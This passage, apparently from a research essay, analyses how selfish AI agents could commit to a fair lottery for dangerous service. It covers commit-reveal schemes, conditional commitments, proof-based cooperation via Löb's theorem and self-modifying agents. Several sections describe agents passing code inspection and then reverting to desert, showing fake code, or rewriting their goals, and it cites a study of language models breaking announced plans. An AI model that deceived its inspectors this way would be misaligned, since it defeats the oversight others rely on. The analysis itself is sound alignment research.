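1. **Commit.** Each agent attaches a long random string to its number, puts both through a one-way function, and publishes the output. Without the string, the others could try all three numbers and see which one matched.
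2. **Reveal.** Each agent publishes its number and string, and the others check them against the earlier output. Say that A picked 2, B picked 1 and C picked 2.
3. **Combine.** The total is 5, which leaves a remainder of 2, so C serves.

If at least one agent picks its number at random and keeps it hidden until the others have committed, all three remainders are equally likely, even if the other two collude. This holds only if every agent reveals its number.

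C can spoil the draw by waiting to reveal its number. Once A and B have revealed 2 and 1, C can work out that it will have to serve. It cannot change its number, but it can keep silent and blame a bad connection. If the group allows one fresh start, C's chance of serving falls from 1/3 to 1/9, and the chance for each of the others rises to 4/9. If the group instead leaves out C's number, C can always avoid serving by picking 1 or 2 at the start. The totals with and without its number then leave different remainders, so at most one of them selects C, and C can get the other by revealing its number or keeping silent.

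The obvious remedy in the warriors' lottery is to require any agent that fails to reveal its number to serve. C would then gain nothing by keeping silent. But an agent whose connection really had failed would also have to serve, and another agent might cut the connection on purpose. Blum relied on a judge who could force Alice or Bob to finish the exchange if one of them disliked the result.

*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) requires participants to pay a deposit and uses a preliminary round to set a random order for revealing. A deposit is unlikely to stop an agent from backing out if it would otherwise face a 50 percent chance of death. The random order prevents an agent from arranging to reveal last, but one agent still has to, and here any agent in that position would be tempted to keep silent.

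Other designs prevent an agent from gaining by withholding its number. *RANDGENER* belongs to a family of protocols in which the other agents can recover a missing number through a deliberately slow calculation. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) adds a number from a blockchain record that does not exist until the deadline for revealing, so the last agent must decide whether to reveal without knowing which choice would save it from being picked.

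### Bind, draw, reveal, serve

The agents first have to bind themselves to accept a particular list and formula, and to serve if selected. For AIs, this may include checking one another's code. The agents then make the draw, reveal the result, and send those selected to serve.

If the agents draw before they bind themselves, the result must stay hidden until they are bound. As long as no agent can read the sealed result, each still has a 0.2 chance of serving, but an agent that opens it can refuse. An organiser could also change the list to suit the result. Fienberg recounts that officials announced the men's serial numbers several days before the 1917 draft lottery, to allay suspicions that they would assign the numbers after the draw to favour certain people.

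If some agents reveal their numbers before the draw is complete, the others can steer it. In the three-agent example, suppose A and B reveal 2 and 1 before C has committed. C can then pick 0, which sends A to fight.

Having agents serve before the result is revealed is no better. If all hundred went to the front to wait for the result and fought at a risk of 0.5 each, they would have done better to surrender. If only twenty went, the group would have to choose them some other way, and those twenty would be relying on the losers of the draw to come and replace them.

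## Getting every agent to bind itself before the draw

Suppose that ninety-nine of the hundred agents have bound themselves to serve if selected and will go ahead whatever the last one does. In the running example, the last agent faces a 0.10 risk of death if it joins them. If it stays out and the others leave it off the list, they draw all twenty warriors from among themselves and it faces no risk. If they keep its name on the list, they have a 0.2 chance of drawing it and ending up one warrior short, which adds 0.05 to the chance of defeat. Its risk is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003. In both cases, its risk is less than a thirtieth of what it would face by joining.

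If one free-rider takes its name off the list, each of the others has a 20/99 chance of serving, and their risk rises only from 0.10 to 0.101. But every agent can reason this way, and if they all stay out, nobody serves and each faces a risk of 0.30.

An agent that binds itself alone does even worse. If the draw goes ahead with all hundred names, it has a 0.2 chance of fighting by itself at a risk of 0.5, and otherwise it faces the 0.30 risk that comes with surrender. Its total risk is 0.34.

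### When an agent may refuse

Game theorists have studied many arrangements in which a random device assigns each player a role. Whether selfish players will go along depends on when they can refuse and how the others respond to a refusal.

In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1974, each player sees its own part and then decides whether to play it, and every player does best to obey as long as the others do. Traffic lights work like this, since a driver who sees red has good reason to stop if the cross traffic has a green light. The warriors' lottery doesn't work like this, because the selected agent faces a risk of 0.5 if it serves and only 0.015 if it deserts.

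Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a weaker requirement in 1978, now called coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player decides whether to commit before it sees its part. If it refuses, the others still play the parts the device gives them, and it has to choose an action without knowing those parts. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a device tells both players to show the same sign and picks each sign a third of the time. A player told to show rock knows the other will show rock too, so it switches to paper and wins. But a player that has to decide beforehand gains nothing by refusing, because any sign it chooses will win, lose and tie equally often.

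Committing early is therefore enough in some games, but not in the warriors' lottery, where an agent that refuses before the draw has a risk of at most 0.003.

Under a conditional commitment, each agent binds itself only if all the others do, so a single refusal leaves the group without any warriors. The refuser then faces a 0.30 risk of death, compared with 0.10 if it joins, so joining is the better choice. The table gives an agent's risk of death in each case, assuming its name is on the list.

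| | The others bind regardless | The others bind only if everyone does | The others stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent binds regardless** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| **Agent binds only if everyone does** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Agent stays out** | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For an agent, binding itself on condition that the others do too is never worse than binding itself unconditionally. It is worse than staying out only if the others have bound themselves unconditionally, which gives them a good reason not to bind themselves that way.

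Adjusting the lottery cannot remove the need for the condition. In the running example, staying a civilian is strictly dominant, meaning that it is better for an agent whatever the others do: a warrior's risk is 0.5 and a civilian's is never above 0.30. Take any lottery that gives agent *i* some chance of serving. Write *μ(a)* for the probability that the lottery assigns the combination of actions *a*, *uᵢ* for the agent's utility, *c* for staying a civilian, and *a₋ᵢ* for what the others do. If the agent ignores the lottery and always stays at home, nothing changes in the draws that would have made it a civilian, and it does strictly better in the draws that would have made it a warrior. On average, then,

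Σ *μ(a)* *uᵢ*(*c*, *a₋ᵢ*) > Σ *μ(a)* *uᵢ*(*a*)

So a lottery that ever sends anybody to fight is not a coarse correlated equilibrium. Such a lottery cannot be a correlated equilibrium either, because an agent that gains on average by ignoring its assignments must gain by ignoring at least one of them. The rewriting in *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* therefore needs the condition too, at least if the agents are selfish and each treats the others' choices as fixed.

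### An experiment on committing to a lottery

People may refuse to commit even to a lottery that is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash versus coarse correlation*, tested this with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. These are the row player's payoffs in pounds:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
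| **B** | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Row always does worse with C than with A, and Column always does worse with Y than with X. Once the players have ruled out C and Y, Row does best with A and Column with X, which pays them £3 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

The experimenters offered the players a device that would choose for them. It picked one of three pairs of actions with equal probability: A and X, which paid £3 each; B and Y, which paid £5 to Row and £2 to Column; or C and Z, which paid £2 to Row and £5 to Column. Each player's expected payoff was about £3.33. If Column committed to the device, Row could expect £3.33 by committing too and at most £2.67 by refusing, so the device was a coarse correlated equilibrium.

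The experiment had 264 subjects, mostly students at Lancaster University. Each took part in one of seven versions and made choices over 20 rounds. In the main version, 48 subjects played in changing pairs, which gave 480 pairings. Both players committed in only 31 of these (6.5 percent), and neither did in 305 (63.5 percent). Subjects committed less often as the rounds went on. With fixed partners, both players committed in 9.2 percent of pairings, which was not significantly different from the rate with changing partners.

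Outside the game, subjects chose the same lottery over a sure £3 for themselves 71 percent of the time. When the choice also set another person's payoff, they took the lottery 66 percent of the time. Dislike of risk or of unequal payoffs therefore does not explain the refusals well.

Georgalos and colleagues suggest that players were avoiding the risk of committing alone. If only one player committed, the device still picked that player's action, and the player's expected payoff was £1.67 instead of the £3 that refusing would have secured. Refusing when the partner committed was a smaller mistake, costing £0.67. With these payoffs, committing is worthwhile only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to commit. Row players committed 24.8 percent of the time and column players 19.2 percent, so refusing had the higher expected payoff.

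If the commitment had taken effect only when both players made it, a player who committed alone could still have got £3. The experiment did not include this option. The paper mentions that Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) designed a mechanism for conditional contributions to a public good and found strong support for it in their experiments.

### What a threat can hold together

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg consider players who can let an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel, act for them. If the intermediary cannot punish a player for opting out, it can sustain only coarse correlated equilibria. If it can direct all the other players against the one that opts out, it can sustain any arrangement that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee itself whatever the others did. The paper calls these arrangements individually rational correlated profiles. In the Prisoner's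 Dilemma, an intermediary that cannot punish can sustain only mutual betrayal, but one that can punish can sustain cooperation.

If the worst the others can do to an agent that refuses is to stop fighting, each agent can keep its risk to 0.30 by staying at home. An intermediary with the power to punish can therefore sustain the warriors' lottery, but it can also sustain a less fair one. If it drew all twenty warriors from the same forty agents, those forty would each face a risk of 0.25 and the other sixty would face none, yet no agent could lower its risk by making the scheme collapse.

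Carrying out the threat hurts the agents that made it. If one agent refuses and the other ninety-nine keep their word, each of them faces a risk of 0.30, compared with 0.101 if they drew lots without the refuser. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's definition allows punishments that hurt the players who carry them out, but an agent that expects the others to relent will refuse. The agents must therefore also bind themselves not to hold a second lottery without the refuser.

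A punishment that falls only on the refuser would be better. For example, the group might be able to leave the refuser outside the defences. Staying out lowers an agent's risk of death by at most 0.10, so a penalty equivalent to an extra 0.10 risk is enough to make joining worthwhile. Deserting after being selected lowers the risk by 0.485, so deterring it takes a penalty nearly five times as large.

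Requiring every agent to bind itself also lets one broken machine block the draw. The group could proceed once ninety-nine of the hundred have joined, but then one agent can safely stay out. Every agent would prefer to be that one, so each has a reason to refuse before the others do.

A third party can apply the condition for the players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI language models in several games, including one in which three players decide whether to contribute to a public good. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider gets 2 and leaves the contributors with 1 each. Players can delegate their decision to a mediator, which acts according to who else has delegated. If the mediator contributes only when all three have delegated, a player that stays out gets 1 instead of 2, which is less than the 1.5 it would get by delegating.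 Without any such arrangement, the models consistently failed to cooperate. Mediators and contracts with binding payments were the most effective remedies tested.

### Commitments that read one another

Without a mediator, agents have to make their commitments depend on one another's, and announcing an intention is not enough. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of six games. When a model broke its word, it had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 percent of the deviations from announcements were already in the private plan. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which produced lasting gaps in their payoffs.

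An agent's source code can be a stronger commitment than an announcement, provided it is the code that will run. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then acts. He called a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one. Such programs can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. The simplest, now known as CliqueBot, compares the other program's text with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. If a player submits anything else, CliqueBot betrays that player, who then does no better than under mutual betrayal.

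In the warriors' lottery, the corresponding program would contain the rule "serve if selected, provided that all hundred agents run this same text". If any agent replaced its copy, that would cancel the scheme for everyone.

This method's weakness is that small differences in the text matter even when they do not affect behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that adding a comment to such a program makes an otherwise identical copy defect against it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, warned that a population of these programs would be close to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of acceptable texts, but somebody would have to choose them in advance.

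This problem is worse for strangers than for a community that can prepare together. The hundred agents could agree on one text and all copy it. But each agent has other code that might interfere with the copied part, and that code will differ between agents built by different designers.

A program could instead simulate the other program to predict what it will do. But when two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

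### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoided the endless regress with a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise betrays the other program. If its axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that betrays it.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates, so mutual betrayal looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Vladimir Slepnev first worked out that they cooperate, using Löb's theorem. The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P* itself. Most statements don't easily meet this condition, but a program that acts whenever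 it finds a proof meets it by design.

Let *A* stand for "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* for "the second FairBot cooperates". Write □*P* for "*P* has a proof". The argument then has five steps:

1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof that the second does, so □*B* → *A*. By the same reasoning, □*A* → *B*.
2. Together these give (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" also proves each part, so □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
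4. From steps 2 and 3, □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so the system proves "*A* and *B*".

Both programs can find this proof, so both cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different formal systems, as long as those systems have enough in common.

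A real program cannot search for proofs forever. Barasz and colleagues noted that a version that checks every proof up to some length will also cooperate with itself if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of such limited programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

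### From two programs to a hundred agents

The same argument works for the warriors' lottery. The agents first agree on how to make the draw. Let *Cᵢ* stand for "whatever the result of the draw, agent *i* does the job it is given". Each agent's code searches for a proof that *Cⱼ* is true for every other agent *j* on the list. If it finds one, the agent does whatever job it draws; otherwise it stays at home.

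Let *E* stand for the statement that *Cᵢ* is true of all hundred agents.

1. A proof of *E* would contain a proof that any given agent's ninety-nine partners will do their jobs.
2. By its own code, that agent would then do its job too.
3. This holds for every agent, so □*E* → *E*.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *E*.

Each agent can therefore find the proof it needs, and no agent has to bind itself first and hope the others follow. If one agent's code keeps it at home whatever happens, *E* is false, so the other ninety-nine find no proof of it and stay at home too. The agent that tried to free-ride then faces 0.30, as conditional commitment requires.

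*Cᵢ* has to cover every result of the draw. Otherwise an agent could pass the test with code that makes it accept a civilian's job but refuse a warrior's. A single proof can cover the general rule, so the agents do not need to check each result separately.

Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot too generous, because it cooperates even with a program that would have cooperated with anyone. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would betray one that always betrays. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it betrays programs that always cooperate. In the lottery, a similar agent would check whether the others would fight without it and, if so, stay out and face a risk of 0.003. This is another reason for the agents to make their willingness to serve depend on everyone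 else's.

### Can agents read one another's code?

The proof assumes programs simple enough to reason about. In a 2013 tournament, entrants submitted arbitrary programs that could read their opponents' code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyze that code failed so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random.

Language models now read code much better than those entrants did. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2 percent after they replaced every name with a meaningless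 string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

The researchers then had another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds of rewriting in each run. Before writing a new program, the model could study its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead a reader. But they gained only moderately at the expense of the honest copies.

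In a simulation of which types would spread, honest and deceptive types could each take over a population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers drove out both. This is weak evidence about the warriors' lottery, because players in both games could respond to the opponent's earlier moves, while a warrior deserts only once, when it is too late for the others to respond. The programs also relied less on reading the opponent's code after the first round.

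Glass tested something closer to a single decision, with strategies written in ordinary prose. One player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum of money with them or keep it all. A language model judges what each strategy requires. Of nine strategies, sharing with exactly those who would share in return scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored lowest, at 40.4. When both players had the winning strategy, sharing and taking were equally consistent with the text, as with two FairBots. The judge chose sharing, but no theorem guaranteed that result. Two other models each agreed with the judge on at least 78 of the 81 decisions.

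### Fake code

In all these games, the organiser runs the programs the players submit. But an agent in the warriors' lottery could show the others one program and run another, or change its program after they checked it. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, since in practice outsiders may be able to question an AI model but not see inside it.

The checks do not have to be perfect, however. Suppose that the others have a probability *v* of catching an agent that shows fake code, and that they cancel the lottery if they do. The faker's risk is then 0.30 if they catch it and 0.003 if they don't. Honesty is the safer choice if

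0.30*v* + 0.003(1 − *v*) > 0.10

This holds when *v* is above about 0.33, so catching about one fake in three is enough. If warriors are certain to die, an honest agent's risk is 0.20 and the others have to catch about two in three. Duclaux and colleagues similarly found that more transparency supported more cooperation in simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas where programs had only partial information about each other.

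False alarms are a bigger problem for a large group. If a check wrongly rejects one honest agent in a hundred, a group of a hundred honest agents will all pass only 37 percent of the time. If it wrongly rejects 12 in a hundred, they will all pass about three times in a million. A group that cancels the lottery if any agent fails therefore needs checks that very rarely reject honest agents, even if they miss many fakes. It could also let agents retry a failed check, though this gives fakers another chance too.

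Another answer is to check one machine instead of a hundred agents. The agents could build a mediator together, inspect its code as they install it, and give it control of whatever bodies or weapons the warriors will use. It would hold the draw only after all hundred had handed over control, and would then send the agents it selected to fight. The agents would not need to trust one another's code, but each would have to be sure that none of the others had kept a way to take back control.

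Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* that people do not have common knowledge of each other's source code. He replied that pure Prisoner's Dilemmas are very rare in real life, because people have reputations to protect, usually care somewhat about others, and can set up incentives. That reply is little help to a community of selfish AIs facing a single battle. They still need a way to check one another's code, and the check is useful only if they keep running that code until the fighting is over.

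## Rewriting an agent so that it serves if selected

Suppose that the agents use conditional commitments and that one of them follows CDT and cares only about its own survival. Before the draw, it can adopt code that will make it serve if selected. The others will inspect its code, and if it keeps the old version they will cancel the lottery, which would raise its risk of death from 0.10 to 0.30. Changing its code causes ninety-nine other agents to go ahead with the scheme, so the agent approves the change even though it has a one-in-five chance of later regretting it.

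The agent would be safer still if it could pass the inspection and then desert when selected, so it has a reason to choose code that binds it only during the inspection. The inspectors have to check both what the code does when the agent loses the draw and how it handles later rewriting.

### The undoing problem

By the time the draw selects the agent, the inspection is over and the others have bound themselves. Deserting is then far safer for the agent than serving, so if it can still rewrite itself and still bases its choices on its own survival, it will restore its old code and desert.

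Demski describes such cases in terms of trust. An agent trusts its later self if it would not want to modify that self. CDT agents often lack this trust. They may wish they could credibly threaten to enforce a contract, but once the other side has broken it, carrying out the threat would leave them worse off, so under CDT they don't. In the lottery, the agent before the draw does not trust the CDT agent it would be afterwards, so it rewrites itself as an agent that serves if selected. The new agent must trust its own later self, or it will soon rewrite itself too.

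The group could avoid the problem by locking every agent's code until the war ends, but a damaged warrior could not repair itself. A clever agent might also get round the lock. For this reason, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) argues that it is more robust to build agents that do not want to modify themselves.

### A patch, a new rule or a new goal

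The smallest change is a patch that dictates one action, such as "if selected, report to the front", and leaves the agent to make every other decision as it did before. The selected agent wants to remove this patch as soon as it learns the result. It may get many chances on the way to the front, because it still deliberates in the old way wherever the patch does not apply. The group could extend the patch to cover every situation until the end of the war, but the agent would then be fighting from a script, and fighting well takes judgement. The patch does have the advantages that it changes little else about the agent and no longer applies once the war is over.

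A new decision rule can leave the agent's goal alone and change how it chooses. For example, the rule might be "follow the plan that gave me the best prospects before the draw, and change my code only in ways that this plan allows". The selected agent still wants to live, but it now compares plans. "Serve if selected" had a risk of 0.10. "Delete this rule if selected" was a plan to desert, which the inspectors would have rejected, so its risk was 0.30. The agent therefore keeps the rule and serves. (An agent whose decision theory already works like this does not need the rewriting.)

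The rule's scope determines how much else it changes in the agent. A narrow rule covers one draw and one war, then lapses. It needs a definition of the war's end that a warrior cannot fake, because an agent that still wants to live has a strong reason to look for a loophole. A general rule covers every case in which the agent would have wanted to commit itself beforehand. After the war, an agent with this rule will keep paying debts that nobody can collect and carrying out threats that no longer benefit it.

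The third possibility is a new utility function under which the agent wants to serve enough to accept the extra 0.485 risk of death. An agent would accept that risk if it valued other lives at a little over 40 percent of its own, or if it placed a high enough value on service itself. In either case, it would not want its old goal back, because that goal would make it desert, which it now considers a bad outcome.

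But a new goal can change the agent's behaviour well beyond the lottery. An agent that values service for its own sake might rig the draw to be picked, or prolong the war. One that cares about its neighbours' lives will treat them differently in peacetime, which the group may welcome but the original, selfish agent would not. The goal also remains after the war, and the agent will resist losing it for the same reason it refused to desert. One commenter under *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* was willing to have soldiers' brains irreversibly altered if that was the most effective way to win. He wanted the agreement made before the lottery to include ways to pacify the army afterwards.

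For AIs, the group could start with a single utility function that values service until peace comes and survival after that, so nobody has to replace it later. An agent with this goal will still want to live through the war, so it must value service enough to outweigh the peaceful years it may lose.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt and colleagues studied these choices in a mathematical model. At each step, the agent picks an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. It can make any modification at any time. The model covers three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value the future.

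A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment, so its best move is to adopt a utility function that gives everything the highest score. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function, and it gives winning and losing the same maximum score.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goals, but it predicts its later actions as if changing its code would not change its policy. It expects the same future with or without a modification, so it may damage itself by accident.

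A *realistic* agent also judges by its present goals, but it knows that if it modifies its code, it will then act on the new code. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already described an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain and therefore never changes its utility function. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues holds even for an agent that chooses arbitrarily between equally good options.

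The theorem explains why the patch fails and the new goal lasts. A realistic agent whose goal is still survival will not keep a patch that sends it to the front. If its goal favours service instead, it will keep its code. A hedonistic agent is unreliable whatever goal the group gives it, because it can replace the wish to serve with a goal that any outcome satisfies. An ignorant agent might drop the service code because it sees no difference between keeping it and dropping it. The inspectors therefore need to know how an agent values its future as well as what it currently wants.

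The theorem that realistic agents keep acting on their original goals assumes that the world responds only to what an agent does, not to changes in its code. This is false before the draw, because the other agents read the code and cancel the lottery if they dislike it. An agent may therefore agree to a new goal at that stage because the change can improve its chances of survival, which is what it originally wanted. After the draw, nobody reads the code any more, so the assumption holds and the agent keeps acting on whichever goal it has by then.

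### Trusting a successor

A warrior may have good reasons to rewrite itself during the war, such as repairing damage. Its new rule should allow such changes and block those that lead to desertion. The obvious way to do this is for the warrior to accept a new version only after proving that the version will serve and will accept only versions that serve.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of successors very like themselves. They found that, in the most straightforward design, an agent that relies on proofs cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle.

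*Working through a small tiling result* explains the difficulty with a puzzle. A program must decide whether to take some chocolate and whether to accept another program as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors that starts with it. Here, taking the chocolate can stand for serving if selected. A program is good if it serves and so does every program in any chain of successors it could start. Program *B* serves, and it accepts a successor whenever it finds a proof that the successor is good.

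1. To accept a copy of itself, *B* must prove that *B* is good, which means proving that every successor it would accept is good.
2. *B* accepts any program that it can prove is good. It therefore has to prove, for every program *X*, that if there is a proof that *X* is good, then *X* is good.
3. Let *X* be a program that deserts. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves the statement in step 2 for *X* also proves that *X* is good.
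4. That conclusion is false. If *B*'s axioms prove only true statements, *B* cannot prove that it is good, so it rejects its own copy.

Löb's theorem helped the agents that cooperate by proof because each had to infer "it is true" from "there is a proof" for only one statement, and their code made that inference valid. *B* needs the same inference for every program, including deserters. It could accept a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would have to accept one with even weaker axioms, so every repair would leave the warrior less able to reason.

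One solution to the puzzle is to redefine a good program as one that serves and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in this same sense. *B* already requires a proof before it accepts any program, so it can show that it meets the new definition and accept its copy. The post describes this fix as brittle. For example, *B* still rejects a program that requires only a proof that a proof exists, even though such a program might be safe.

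Other researchers have changed the logic or accepted less than full proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including those behind most game-theoretic models of agents, become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves. It offers two logics that avoid this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes approximate trust over a limited period, since a system cannot fully certify its successor. That may be enough for a warrior, which has to stay loyal only until the war ends.

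Demski replaces proofs with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. One result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, using its initial beliefs. For every policy that includes self-modification, some policy without it produces the same outward behaviour. If the payoff depends only on that behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. In the lottery, this assumption fails if the others demand exactly one version of the code, because an agent with different code then gains by rewriting itself to match. The assumption holds if they accept any code that they can show will serve if selected.

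Demski finds this result unsatisfying because a real agent cannot settle all its future actions in one calculation. A second theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time and does not know in advance what it will choose. But the agent must know how good its later choice will be, which Demski compares to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. The theorem also allows each self-modification to change only one later action.

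### Imperfect checks and small errors

A warrior that tests new versions of itself instead of demanding proofs cannot sort them all correctly either. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof uses a program that runs the check on itself and behaves well only if the check rejects it. A warrior built this way would desert if accepted and serve if rejected. Letting the check make random choices does not help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

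The warrior can stay safe by rejecting every change it is unsure about, but it will then reject some useful repairs. It could also simulate each new version for a fixed number of steps. Moser and colleagues show that this works if the only aim is a good score within those steps. However, that score can rise with every accepted change while the agent's true performance falls. For example, a warrior that simulates thirty days of fighting could accept a version that deserts the day after.

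Small errors of judgement can also grow. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider agents whose choices fall slightly short of the best available. Let ε be the most value that the agent may lose in this way, and let γ, a number below 1, be its discount factor: it multiplies the value of anything one step away by γ. A loss at step *t* therefore shrinks by a factor of γ^(*t*−1) when the agent looks at it from step 1. An agent that may lose ε now can adopt code that will lose as much as

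ε / γ^(*t*−1)

at step *t*, up to everything it could still have gained. For example, suppose that γ is 0.9, that ε is 0.01, and that each step is worth at most 1, so the whole future is worth at most 10. The possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps, and by step 67 it can reach the full 10.

Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount factors do not deteriorate like this, and they do no worse than similar agents that cannot modify themselves. The exponential loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will suffer it. But its possibility is a reason for the group to hold the draw soon after the agents bind themselves and to allow few changes before the war ends.

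The limit also applies to the average loss across all possible outcomes, so an agent can stay within it and still do very badly in a rare case. In a group of a million that needs twenty warriors, each agent has a one-in-50,000 chance of selection. Code that fails only when the agent is selected would look almost faultless on average.

### Stages that expect one another to desert

An agent that acts over several days is like a team with a different member acting each day, where each member must guess what the later ones will do. The members can fail to cooperate even if they all have the same goal.

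Suppose a selected agent has a new goal that gives every life equal weight. The fighting lasts two days, with a 0.29 risk of death each day, or about 0.5 overall. A warrior that leaves after the first day saves nobody. If the agent expects its second-day stage to stay, it should stay too, because the full service saves 1.2 civilian lives on average and adds 0.485 to its own risk of death. If it expects that stage to run, it should run at once, because fighting on the first day would only put it in danger.

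The pessimistic expectation is wrong here. On the second day, staying would still save 1.2 lives on average, for an added risk of only about 0.28, so the agent would stay at that stage. But if it has already fled, which was reasonable given what it expected, it never learns that the expectation was wrong. Reading its own code might reassure the agent, if it can work out what the code will do.

An agent that distrusts its later stages can also end up following a rule that is too strict. Suppose each stage believes that a single act of disobedience, however justified, will lead all later stages to desert. Each stage then obeys even pointless orders to protect the rule. This pattern is stable, but the agent would do better if it could trust its later stages to make an exception and then return to duty.

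### Orders and exceptions

Yudkowsky argued that an uncoordinated mob gets slaughtered, so rational soldiers would commit to obeying their captain unless somebody could show that another way of making group decisions worked better. One commenter suggested that a soldier should refuse an immoral order only if losing the war would be better than obeying. He had no good rule for stupid orders, but thought unconditional obedience might be best if disastrous ones were rare enough. Another proposed disobeying when the result would be worse if everyone followed orders than if everyone did as they liked.

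Both tests depend on when the agent applies them and whose interests it counts. In the running example, a selected agent that counts only its own interests would rather lose the war than serve, even when there is nothing wrong with the order. It is also better off if everyone does as they like, because all twenty warriors then desert. If the agent judges by its own interests after the draw, either exception lets every selected agent go home. The agents that inspect the code before the draw can foresee this, so they should treat the exception as a plan to desert.

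If the same tests are applied ex ante, the warriors are still bound by ordinary orders, because the lottery's risk is 0.10 and the risk from surrender is 0.30. But a disastrous order may not bind them. Suppose the captain orders an attack that will kill all twenty warriors and still leave a 0.9 chance of defeat. An agent that did not know whether it would be a warrior would put its risk at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.42, which is worse than surrender. If the attack cut the chance of defeat below about 0.42, the agent's total risk would be less than 0.30, and the warriors would have to obey even though they would all die.

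Somebody must estimate these chances after the draw, when nobody is neutral. Warriors would gain from a finding that the order was hopeless, and civilians would lose from it. The agents could therefore agree before the draw on what evidence would count and on a program to assess it.

Warriors may also refuse sound orders by mistake. If each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, one of the twenty will be missing on average, which adds 0.05 to the chance of defeat. This raises each agent's ex ante risk from 0.10 to about 0.107. If the captain gives one order per war, and a bad order is always as bad as the attack above, the exception is worth having only if more than about 6 percent of orders are bad.

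One commenter warned that soldiers might abuse a right to refuse. On the related subject of torture, he thought the law should always forbid and punish it, so that anyone who believed it necessary would have to accept a heavy punishment. The group could adapt this idea: if a warrior refuses an order, the group sends it to a post just as dangerous as the one it refused. A selfish agent would then have no reason to invent an excuse, because refusing would not improve its chances of survival.

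If the agents care only about their own survival, their new code needs a separate exception for immoral orders. An order to kill the barbarians' children might make every member of the group safer, so it would pass a test based on the group's own risks. An agent that objects to such orders has to get the exception written into the code before it binds itself. If it waits until after the draw, its new code may make it obey.

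## Serving without having been rewritten

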